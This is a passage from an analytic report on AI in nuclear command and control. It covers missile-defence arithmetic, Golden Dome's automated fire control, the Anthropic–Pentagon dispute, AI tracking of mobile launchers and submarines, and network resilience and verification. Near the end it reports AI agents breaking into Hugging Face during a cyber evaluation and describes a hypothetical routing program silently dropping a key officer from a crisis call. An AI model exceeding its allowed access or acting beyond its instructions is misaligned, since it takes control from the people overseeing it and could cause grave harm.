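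| Discrimination | How the defender uses 40 interceptors | Warheads that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | One at each of 40 objects | 4 |
| Imperfect | Three or four at each of 12 suspected warheads | About 1.5 |
| Perfect | Four at each of 10 warheads | About 0.26 |

Most of the 1.5 comes from the one warhead that the software misclassified as a decoy, because the defender fired nothing at it. A cautious defender might therefore keep some interceptors for objects that the software has classified as decoys.

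Even with perfect discrimination, there is about a 23% chance that at least one nuclear warhead gets through. This figure also rests on the optimistic assumption that shots are independent. Interceptors of the same type share a design, and may all rely on the same radar and classifier. Suppose that one time in ten a common fault makes every shot at a warhead miss, and that otherwise each shot has a 67% chance of hitting. A single shot still succeeds 60% of the time, but with four shots at each warhead, about 1.1 of the ten warheads now get through on average, roughly four times as many as with independent shots.

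Checking whether each shot has hit before firing the next can save a lot of interceptors. With a maximum of four shots per warhead, the defender would use an average of only 1.6 interceptors and get the same protection as firing four at once. This requires reliable assessment and enough time for several attempts. Faster software helps with both, but it doesn't shorten the interceptors' flight time.

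Software cannot make up for having too few interceptors against a large attack. Forty interceptors, each with a 60% chance of hitting, would destroy at most 24 warheads on average. If 300 warheads arrived, an average of at least 276 would get through, and 260 would get through even if every interceptor hit. Russia has well over a thousand warheads on its long-range forces. AI can therefore make a big difference against a few North Korean missiles, but only a small one against a full Russian attack unless the United States also builds far more interceptors.

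### Golden Dome and its command software

Golden Dome is an attempt to greatly expand US missile defence. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for defence against all kinds of missile attack from Russia, China and smaller powers, but the current plan starts more modestly. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that it was giving priority to defence against small attacks by rogue states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, mostly connects existing equipment, and the second, due in 2035, adds newer technology.

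Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would fully carry out the executive order. Guetlein says outside estimates rest on a misunderstanding of the design, but the Pentagon has refused the budget office's requests for briefings on it.

The programme depends on command software to connect radars, satellites and launchers that different services bought from different companies at different times. Guetlein called this software a "glue layer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. The group of companies developing it, which had grown to nine by August 2026, includes Anduril and Palantir (GovConWire, *Anduril, Palantir Help Advance Golden Dome Software*).

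AI's role in Golden Dome is still vague. *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (Defense One, 2025) reports that Pentagon slides mentioned an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials didn't explain how it would work. Someone who attended the briefing said AI would help because the system might have to deal with hundreds of Russian or Chinese missiles instead of a dozen from North Korea or Iran, and software can sort through them much faster than people can.

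The Army is more specific about its aim of needing fewer people. Major General Frank Lozano, who oversaw its missile programmes, told Defense News in 2025 that AI-enabled fire control would "help us reduce the manpower footprint". That October, Defense One (2025) quoted him as saying that quick targeting with AI, and even "minimal manning" of some command posts, would be key to winning future air-defence battles. *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (Seck, 2026) reported that the Army has since earmarked an air-defence unit for Golden Dome. Smaller crews cost less and can work from safer places. They also leave fewer people to notice a mistake, which can matter a great deal, as Patriot's history of shooting down friendly aircraft shows.

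The programme ran its first two large tests in 2026, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the vice director, said the tests were meant to validate and stress-test software and new links between sensors and weapons. In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command system had "passed with flying colors", according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

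Those words are hard to assess because the programme has published few details about, for example, how many targets the system tracked, how often it chose the wrong one, or which decisions AI made. *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome* (Albon, 2026) reports that Guetlein also told reporters that DOT&E did not oversee the June test. A separate body leads the checking and coordinates with DOT&E. The tests probably show that the parts can exchange data, which is an achievement given how many there are, but they don't yet show that AI improves interception.

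Gibson expects bigger tests over the following year, and the programme plans to add interceptors to the network in 2027. These plans depend on funding from Congress, which provided about $25 billion in 2025. Guetlein warned in August that without more there would be "no Golden Dome", but by November Holmes said she was not worried, since the office had already committed all its money to contracts. A Senate committee has proposed about $9.8 billion for 2027, but also wants an independent cost estimate.

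### Why a machine might fire an interceptor

The Pentagon reserves nuclear decisions for people but is much more open to automatic missile defence. In September, Guetlein said command of Golden Dome could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerated, according to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026).

There are good reasons for the difference. A nuclear strike kills people and invites retaliation, while an interceptor that hits a missile in space may kill nobody. If the alarm was false, the interceptor will probably find nothing to hit. A president who waits can still retaliate from submarines, but a defender who waits too long can no longer stop the missile. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, makes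 a similar argument about having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He calls an automatic response low-risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you".

That is true only if the software has identified the object correctly. The risk is greatest for space-based interceptors, which Golden Dome may include. They would have to reach a missile while its engines were still burning, so the decision to fire would come within a minute or two of launch, when the missile's destination might still be unclear. At this stage, a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew looks much like a missile. Dichter's classifier, described earlier, distinguished the two well, but only in a small test. If an automated American system destroyed a Chinese space rocket, China would regard it as an attack.

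Ground-based interceptors can cause a different misunderstanding. They are large rockets, and one fired from Alaska at a North Korean missile could appear on Russian radar as a missile heading roughly towards Russia. An automatic system might fire dozens within minutes, before anyone in Washington could call Moscow to explain.

Automatic fire can also waste interceptors. A system that fires four at each suspected warhead would use 40 on ten false tracks, and an enemy who learned what triggered it could create such tracks cheaply before the real attack. People also waste interceptors; Gopalaswamy and Dant note that American warships in the Red Sea shot down drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much.

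Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but think its planners have neglected the question of who decides when to increase automation. They want the government to write the rules in advance and rehearse them. Their model is Israel's civil-defence command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds without anyone's approval. The Israeli system is a useful example of preparation, but a false siren only sends people to shelters, so the standard for firing a weapon should be higher.

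Supervision offers a middle course. Dan Wald of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton told Defense One that people could move from "in the loop", approving each shot, to "on the loop", watching and stepping in when necessary. This might let two people do the work of a dozen. But if the system assigns hundreds of interceptors in seconds, two people can hardly judge each shot. They could set broader limits, such as the regions where it may fire automatically and the number of interceptors it must hold back. A sensible rule would allow automatic fire at warheads already falling towards the United States, but require a person's approval to hit a rocket still climbing from another country's territory.

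### The argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Automatic missile defence became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic barred the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses".

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December 2025 Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a hypothetical question. If hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them, would the company refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons? People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear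 attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* instead describes an intercontinental missile and a meeting in January. In that account, a defence official characterises Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

Anthropic called this account "patently false". A spokesperson told Albergotti that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have allowed its models to support missile defence and similar uses. Amodei repeated in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

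Michael's later account partly supports Anthropic. In the podcast interview that SecurityWeek reported, Michael recalled the company offering one exception for the Chinese missile and another for a swarm of drones. Michael objected that "exceptions doesn't work", because nobody can list everything the military may need AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic argued that today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that its two restrictions were narrow.

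The two sides disagree about what Amodei said, but both say Anthropic was willing to permit missile defence by the end of the talks. The larger disagreement was over whether a supplier may set limits in advance and make exceptions to them. Michael's worry about unforeseen needs is reasonable, since a commander can't renegotiate a contract during an attack. But permission for all lawful uses doesn't make a model reliable enough for any of them. The hypothetical also reveals little about the technology missile defence needs. A small program built to classify radar echoes seems a better choice for a 90-second decision than a general-purpose language model, which might be more useful beforehand, for writing software or planning tests.

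The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from defence work, and the company sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the company had asked all the court's judges to reconsider. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

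### Does better defence make nuclear war less likely?

Supporters of missile defence say it limits damage if deterrence fails and discourages small attacks. The arithmetic supports the second claim. A state that threatened to fire one missile at an American city would face four interceptors and, on the generous assumptions above, a 97% chance of failure. It could no longer rely on that threat, and to be confident of success it would have to fire many missiles and risk a much larger war.

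Defence could also give a president more time to decide whether to retaliate. In *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say*, Vergun (2026) quotes Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's senior space-policy official, saying that Golden Dome will protect the country's "second-strike capability" as well as its people. If interceptors could stop a small surprise attack on Washington, the president would have less reason to retaliate before the warheads landed. This benefit is greatest when the warning is doubtful, because a president could order an interception and wait for more evidence before retaliating.

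The case against missile defence starts with the forces a rival would have left after an American attack. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and an American first strike destroys 270. The rival fires the remaining 30, each with three decoys. The table applies the earlier assumptions to this retaliation.

| Rival's surviving warheads | American interceptors | Discrimination | Warheads that get through, on average |
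|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | None | 24 |
| 30 | 40 | Perfect | About 10 |
| 30 | 100 | Perfect | About 1.5 |
| 60, after the rival doubles its arsenal | 100 | Perfect | About 14 |

If the software worked perfectly, 40 interceptors could stop two-thirds of this weakened retaliation, though they would barely affect an attack by all 300 warheads. With 100 interceptors, almost nothing would get through. The rival's planners can't rely on American restraint, especially if they think American intelligence is getting better at finding their launchers. This is true even though an American president might never consider such a strike, and even ten nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe. One obvious response, shown in the last row, is to build more warheads. The rival could also add better decoys or plan to fire sooner.

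AI makes this problem worse because rivals can't see improvements in secret software. The 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences relied on each side's ability to count the other's interceptors and see its large radars from space, but a radar looks the same before and after it gets new classification software. A cautious rival may assume that the software works better than it does and build more weapons to counter a capability the United States doesn't have.

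In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and accused the United States of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive weapons, which they consider a basic principle of strategic stability. China's foreign ministry later said that the United States was seeking absolute security at other countries' expense, and urged it to abandon the project. The Kremlin's spokesperson was milder that month, calling Golden Dome a sovereign matter for the United States but suggesting that it made new arms-control talks necessary.

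The main American reply, given in Berkowitz's testimony, is that rivals are already expanding and diversifying their arsenals and that existing defences are falling behind. Officials can also point to Guetlein's stated priority of defending against a small attack. Russia has its own missile defence, with nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow.

The timing partly supports the Americans. China began building hundreds of new missile silos several years before anyone proposed Golden Dome, so Golden Dome can't have started that expansion, though earlier American defences may have contributed. When President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and other new weapons in 2018, he described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty. During the Cold War, Britain likewise responded to the Soviet interceptors around Moscow by spending about £1 billion on giving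 its submarine missiles decoys and hardened warheads that could get past them.

Rivals also have reason to doubt Guetlein's assurance about small attacks. The executive order named defence against "peer" adversaries as a goal, and Collins still told Congress in April that the agency was working to deliver what the order requires. Planners in Beijing have to consider what the system could become by 2035. Limiting the number of interceptors would be better evidence of limited aims than any statement, and it would let the United States keep improving its software against North Korea with less effect on China. Such a limit would be harder to arrange in space. Because satellites move, only a small share of orbiting interceptors is in range of a given launch site at any moment, so even a defence against a few missiles would need a large fleet.

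## Does AI-aided intelligence threaten the other side's deterrent?

After a first strike, the attacker's missile defences have to stop only the missiles that survived, and how many survive depends largely on whether the attacker knew where they were. Strategists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and command system, rather than its cities, a counterforce attack. Russia and China protect some of their missiles by carrying them on mobile launchers, which are large trucks that can leave their bases and hide. The five oldest nuclear powers all keep missiles on submarines too. AI that helps analysts find these weapons is a support use, but it could still weaken a rival's second-strike capability.

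AI matters less for missiles in silos, because their locations are already known. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that improved accuracy has made silos vulnerable. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarises their article, a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

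### Finding launchers on land

The United States probably collects far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote a 2025 article on AI and deterrence with the former White House official Nikita Lalwani, told the podcast 80,000 Hours how AI could help. A program could learn what a launcher looks like from old images, including pictures of Chinese launchers on parade in Beijing, and then look for launchers in new images.

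Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, conditions that once hid moving launchers. They send out pulses and combine the echoes received along their path into one sharp image. Another radar technique, moving target indication, picks out vehicles because their motion changes the frequency of the echo. It loses a launcher that stops, so software has to work out whether a truck that drives off hours later is the same one.

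AI helps mainly by reducing the area analysts have to search. An hour after they lose sight of a launcher that can drive at 60 km/h, it could be anywhere within about 11,300 square kilometres. Software that uses data on the roads, the bridges strong enough for a heavy truck and the unit's habits might narrow that to a few stretches of road.

The best public evidence comes from the wars against Iran, which has no nuclear weapons but hides its conventional missiles much as nuclear powers hide their nuclear ones. In 1991 the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Israel did much better against Iran in 2025. Hvylya's *Israel Claims 300 Missile Launchers Destroyed* quotes the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, who calls it arguably the first air campaign to hit mobile launchers on a large scale. He attributes this to prewar intelligence on bases and routes, and probably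 to many drones overhead. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that the campaign should worry nuclear planners elsewhere, particularly in China.

In the 2026 war, Iran hid launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026) reports that a crew that left its hiding place could come under attack within minutes. Disguise sometimes failed, as Militarnyi's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks* reports.

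Estimates of the overall result varied widely. Less than two weeks into the war, Israel's military chief said that Iran had lost about two-thirds of its launchers (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*). According to a CNN report relayed in April, half were intact, including some that strikes had buried but not destroyed (Kogan, 2026, *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact*). By May, an American official thought Iran still had about 75% of its prewar mobile launchers (Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima, 2026, *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran Can Outlast Trump’s Hormuz Blockade for Months*).

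These figures may not measure the same things, and by May Iran had reopened nearly all its underground missile stores. Even so, the attackers evidently struggled to tell how much they had destroyed, although their aircraft flew over Iran largely unchallenged. A nuclear-armed state that kept 75 of its 100 launchers would still have a powerful deterrent.

Russia and China would be harder targets than Iran because their air defences could shoot down drones. Iranian crews also gave away their positions by firing repeatedly for weeks, whereas a nuclear launcher might need to fire only once. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, but AI's own contribution is unclear because there is no public count of the launchers it helped to find.

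Without drones overhead, an attacker would depend on satellites. In a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald (2021) modelled the use of radar satellites to track mobile launchers. In the model, tracking required at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and the defender could defeat the system with cheap countermeasures, some of which it already had.

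### Finding submarines at sea

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Machine learning might pick out the faint sound of a submarine's machinery from the noise of waves and merchant ships. It could also combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors, which respond to the steel hull, and satellite radar, which can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

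There is no public evidence that AI has made missile submarines on patrol vulnerable, though a navy that achieved this would have good reason to keep it secret. But submarines have been vulnerable before. The Belfer Center says the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy thinks that even then the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

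The size of the ocean is a major obstacle to finding submarines. If a drone could hear a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away (a figure invented for illustration), it would take about 38,500 drones to cover 10 million square kilometres without gaps. An attacker could concentrate on ports and narrow waters instead, but Russia and China can most easily destroy drones and sensors near their own coasts.

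Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects satellites to help find submarines by firing laser pulses into the sea, and writes that in clear weather these could detect submarines as deep as 200 metres. But the light has to travel down and back, and if each metre of water removed 3% of it, about 0.2% would be left after a round trip to a depth of 100 metres and 0.0005% after one to 200 metres. Tom Stefanick, whose paper Winter-Levy recommends, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

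### Why small gains can matter

A hypothetical case shows what better tracking could achieve. A state's only nuclear forces are 100 launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance, *p*, of finding and destroying each one. The chance that none survives is *p* to the power of 100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
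|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 3 in 100,000 | 35% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

An improvement from 90% to 99% cuts the average number of survivors from ten to one and raises the chance of disarming the state from almost zero to more than a third.

AI-aided intelligence puts small arsenals in much more danger than large ones. According to Geist and Lohn's RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), the United States wants to track the launchers of a minor nuclear power, but Russia and China fear that the same technology could later threaten their own.

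Specialists disagree about whether cutting the number of surviving weapons from ten to one would matter politically. Winter-Levy says most academics think it would not, because even a few nuclear explosions would be devastating. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, describes a similar view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. But American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is much less terrible than losing twenty. A rival can't be sure which view a future American president will take.

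### Why a real attack would be harder

Even if an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance against each. That chance has to cover every step, from finding a launcher to destroying it. If the attacker finds 95% of the launchers and destroys 95% of those, it destroys only about 90% of the total.

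AI helps most with finding launchers, but launchers can move while the missile is on its way. A launcher driving at 60 km/h could be 10 kilometres away after ten minutes. Geist and Lohn report that, with a ten-minute flight, covering one launcher would take three of the most powerful American submarine warheads or five of a smaller type. An attack on 100 launchers would therefore take 300 or 500 warheads. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby could be enough for each launcher, but moving them into range would alarm the defender.

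The attacker would also have to hit everything at nearly the same time, because the first explosion would alert the remaining forces. Suppose the state in the example also had six submarines at sea, and the attacker had a 90% chance of sinking each. The chance of sinking all six would be 53%. At 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 launchers is 37%, and the chance of destroying both the launchers and the submarines is about 19%. Even one surviving submarine would be a disaster for the attacker, because it could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

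Finally, the launchers' chances of escape are linked. If the same software looks for all of them, a new kind of camouflage could hide many at once. Suppose the attacker normally has a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but one time in ten a shared error cuts this to about 91%. The average is still 99%, and the chance of destroying them all is about 81%, up from 37% if the outcomes were independent. But there is also a one-in-ten chance that about nine launchers survive, whereas with independent outcomes the chance of nine or more surviving is about one in a million. The attacker can't rehearse against a real opponent, so it has no good way to find out how likely a shared error is.

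A leader might not believe the software anyway. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a table-top exercise in which players had more confidence in advice from people than from machines. Lalwani asks whether a president told that AI had found all of China's nuclear weapons would simply accept it.

### Will seekers gain more than hiders?

Lieber and Press think the long-term trend favours those searching for nuclear forces over those hiding them. Sensors are becoming more varied and persistent, and computers can process their data faster. They expect weaker states with small arsenals to struggle to keep their forces survivable, though they don't claim that doing so is impossible. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, partly because fewer warheads on each side would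 mean fewer targets to destroy.

Sceptics reply that states hiding launchers will adapt, often cheaply. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and decoys that look and behave like launchers. Ordinary traffic would also cause false alarms. If 100 launchers were hidden among a million heavy trucks, a classifier that recognised 99% of launchers and mistook only 0.1% of trucks for them would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 trucks. An attacker aiming three warheads at each would need about 3,300, roughly twice as many as the New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy. Following vehicles over time would remove many of the false targets, but good decoys would add more.

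AI can also help a state hide its nuclear forces. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND study, argued in a 2023 book that states could use AI to improve deception and so offset better surveillance. For example, a state could test its camouflage against image classifiers before using it. It would not know which classifier the attacker used, but some tricks that fool one classifier also fool others.

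Pimpale answers that a large lead in AI could make surveillance so cheap that hiders could not keep up. He suggests that by the mid-2030s AI might cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold. MacDonald's radar system would then cost tens of billions of dollars, which the United States could easily afford.

Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cut look difficult. At two space-launch companies, research, development and administration account for between half and two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all that work at no cost, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach a tenfold cut, AI would also have to reduce the cost of materials, components, manufacturing and launch operations by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects some savings there, because some parts, such as the instruments satellites use to find their orientation, cost far more than the materials they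 are made from. But a cheaper constellation would still face the countermeasures MacDonald describes.

The sceptics' case is stronger at present, particularly for submarines and large arsenals, but it depends on states noticing threats to their hidden forces in time. Winter-Levy points out that rivals could see thousands of new sensors going into the sea, but might not see a sudden improvement in software that analyses data the United States already collects. A state could then be vulnerable for months without knowing it, or believe it was vulnerable when it was not.

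### How a frightened rival might respond

Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system needs only to look capable to be destabilising. They think one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does, because it would leave both sides uncertain. American officials may sincerely regard such systems as defensive. In July 2026, Schiess, the nominee for Space Force chief, called satellites that track moving targets, along with the ability to disrupt Chinese military space systems, a top priority for deterrence (Wolfe 2026, *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*). The service has since established its first operational unit for this work (Aviation Week, *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*). The satellites could help to defend Taiwan by finding conventional missile launchers, but Chinese planners have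 to consider that they could also find nuclear ones.

A rival that feared losing its launchers could protect them in several ways, most of which would create new dangers.

| Rival's response | What it gains | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sending launchers out earlier and driving them faster | The attacker has more ground to search | Accidents, and an opponent who takes the movement for preparation to attack |
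| Reducing radio contact with crews | The attacker intercepts fewer signals | Leaders find it harder to restrain crews |
| Letting lower-ranking commanders launch | Killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation | More people could start a nuclear war by mistake |
| Launching on warning | The missiles leave before the attack arrives | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |
| Building more launchers and decoys | The attacker needs more warheads | An arms race |

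Russia may already have responded in this way. Geist and Lohn think worries about the vulnerability of its mobile missiles led Russia to rely more on launching during an attack and to reinvest in large silo-based missiles it had once planned to give up.

The danger would be greatest in a crisis or a conventional war. The American military might search for Chinese conventional missile launchers, and China might think the search was aimed at its nuclear forces. If the United States then destroyed some of those forces with conventional weapons, Chinese leaders might feel pressure to use the rest before losing them too. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers. This would leave the satellites in place but give the defender more time.

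### Intelligence that reassures

Better intelligence can also calm a crisis. A government that fears a surprise attack may be less likely to act on the fear if it can see that the other side's missiles are still in their garages and its submarines still in port. Geist and Lohn argue that if states had less chance to prepare an attack in secret, their rivals could feel safer with smaller arsenals. But they say this would require both sides to have comparable intelligence and justified confidence in the system, and neither to be planning an attack. At present the United States has a large advantage in surveillance, and the weaker side is more likely to feel exposed than reassured.

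AI-aided intelligence is also more reassuring in calm periods. If a state has moved its launchers out of their bases out of fear, AI can accurately report the movement without revealing the motive.

The case for using AI to check arms-control agreements is stronger. In 2021, independent American researchers found China's new silo fields in commercial satellite images. AI could search much larger areas for such construction and flag images for human inspectors to examine. Missing a launcher would matter much less in an inspection than in an attack, because inspectors would have more chances to find it and a few extra missiles would rarely change the nuclear balance.

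Verification also needs much less detailed information than targeting, because an inspector has to know how many launchers a state owns, while an attacker has to know where each one is at that moment. The 1991 START treaty used this difference. Each side could ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open at certain bases so that satellites could count them, but neither had to reveal where its launchers went afterwards. A future agreement could use AI to count launchers in images taken every few weeks, and limit the number of radar satellites so that neither side could follow launchers continuously. MacDonald's estimate of 50 or more satellites suggests there is room for such a limit. However, better software could lower the number needed, and inspectors can count satellites much more easily than they can check software.

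## Communications, maintenance and cyber defence

A state that can't find its opponent's missiles might instead try to cut them off from their orders. AI could help to keep communication links open, repair equipment before it fails and keep intruders out of the software. Many specialists consider these its safest uses, because none involves judging an attack or advising a president. They are mostly right, but a network that connects the wrong people can also affect a nuclear decision, and attackers can use AI too.

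### Getting messages through a damaged network

American launch orders already travel by several routes at once. Hays lists ultra-high-frequency radio, satellite links and very-low-frequency signals that reach submerged submarines. In a war, an enemy could jam some links and destroy others, and nuclear explosions could black out radio over large areas.

Rerouting can make a message more likely to get through a damaged network. Suppose a message has to cross three stages, with four links at each stage, and an attack leaves each link with a 50% chance of working. If the links are joined into four fixed routes, a route works only when all three of its links survive, and the chance that at least one route works is 41%. If relay stations can switch the message to any working link, it fails only when all four links at the same stage are down, so its chance of getting through rises to 82% with no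 extra equipment.

Ordinary routing software can do this switching, as it does on the internet. To be useful, a learning program would have to do more, such as telling from a signal's pattern whether a link is jammed, broken or temporarily fading. Hays thinks AI could detect and route around disruptions faster than human operators. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System already combines AI with networks whose stations relay messages for one another, though Hays notes that the Air Force has not formally brought the system into nuclear operations.

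Launch orders would probably gain the least from this, because they are short and go out on every route anyway. A conference call would gain more, because it needs a two-way connection that lasts for minutes.

### A conference with one person missing

In a hypothetical case, jamming breaks up a president's conference about a possible attack. Eight of the nine participants need one channel each to reconnect. The ninth, an officer at a warning centre who knows that the radars have detected nothing, needs three because the call has to pass through relays. Connecting everyone would take 11 channels, but the surviving network can carry only ten. The routing software is designed to reconnect as many people as possible, and within seconds it restores contact with the other eight and leaves out the officer.

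The software has done well by its own measure. The people on the call may not notice a problem either, since Blair observed that advisers sometimes fail to join in time even when the equipment works. Hays warns that rerouting could bypass key decision-makers and cause a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority to whoever is still connected. If the missing person were the president, the others might assume the president was dead and turn to a successor, and the software would have helped to determine who could order a nuclear strike.

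Dropping one junior listener would have made room for the officer. Commanders therefore need to decide in advance whom the software must connect first. The screen should also show who is missing and whether the software left them out or the enemy cut them off. An operator should be able to change the software's choice. Without these measures, the software can be called "low-risk" only when it carries routine traffic.

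### Predicting failures and detecting intruders

Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among the existing uses of machine learning in NC3. A program learns from past records which readings tended to come before a breakdown, then looks for the same pattern in working equipment. Ordinary faults can have serious effects. In October 2010, an equipment failure at an Air Force base in Wyoming cut a control centre's contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. However, a program can't predict faults that give no warning, and specialised equipment that exists in small numbers may not have failed often enough to provide much training data. An attacker who changed the maintenance software's data could also make healthy equipment look faulty, so that crews took it out of service.

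Intrusion detection applies the anomaly detection described earlier to network traffic instead of sensor readings. Much of a command network's traffic is routine, which makes anomalies easier to detect. In a crisis, however, staff send unfamiliar messages at odd hours, so false alarms would probably become more common when operators have the least time to deal with them.

A false alarm wastes an operator's time, but does more damage if the software acts on it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing agents that defend important networks on their own, according to Hays. An agent that disconnected every computer it flagged as compromised could cut off a command post that was working normally, and an attacker might deliberately trigger this.

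Such an agent might also exceed its instructions. According to the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. A defensive agent in a command network should therefore have physical limits as well as written ones. For example, it should not be connected to the equipment that carries the president's conference.

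### Translating and proving software

AI can also rewrite old programs in modern languages. Engineers can then run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but this only catches mistakes that show up on the inputs they try. Even a perfect translation carries over any errors in the original.

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee. Engineers state a property precisely, such as "no input can crash this program", and then prove mathematically that the program has it. A small separate program, the proof checker, examines every step. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs well suited to AI. If a language model writes nonsense, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

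In DARPA's HACMS programme, a drone running seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof, withstood six weeks of attacks by an expert team. According to *CSLib* (2026), a paper about a shared library of computer-science proofs, seL4's proof took more than 20 person-years and about 480,000 lines of specification and proof. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, so each line of code needed about 55 lines of specification and proof.

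AI has now made formal software verification much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the work took a few weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in 239 test programs built from the libraries. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

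In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs closer to what a command network needs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify code from the messaging service Signal. The proofs cover authentication, which stops someone from impersonating a sender, and forward secrecy, which protects old messages if an attacker later steals the keys. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that they apply to a test program for one-to-one messages, not to the whole library. They therefore don't cover a command conference, which connects many people at once.

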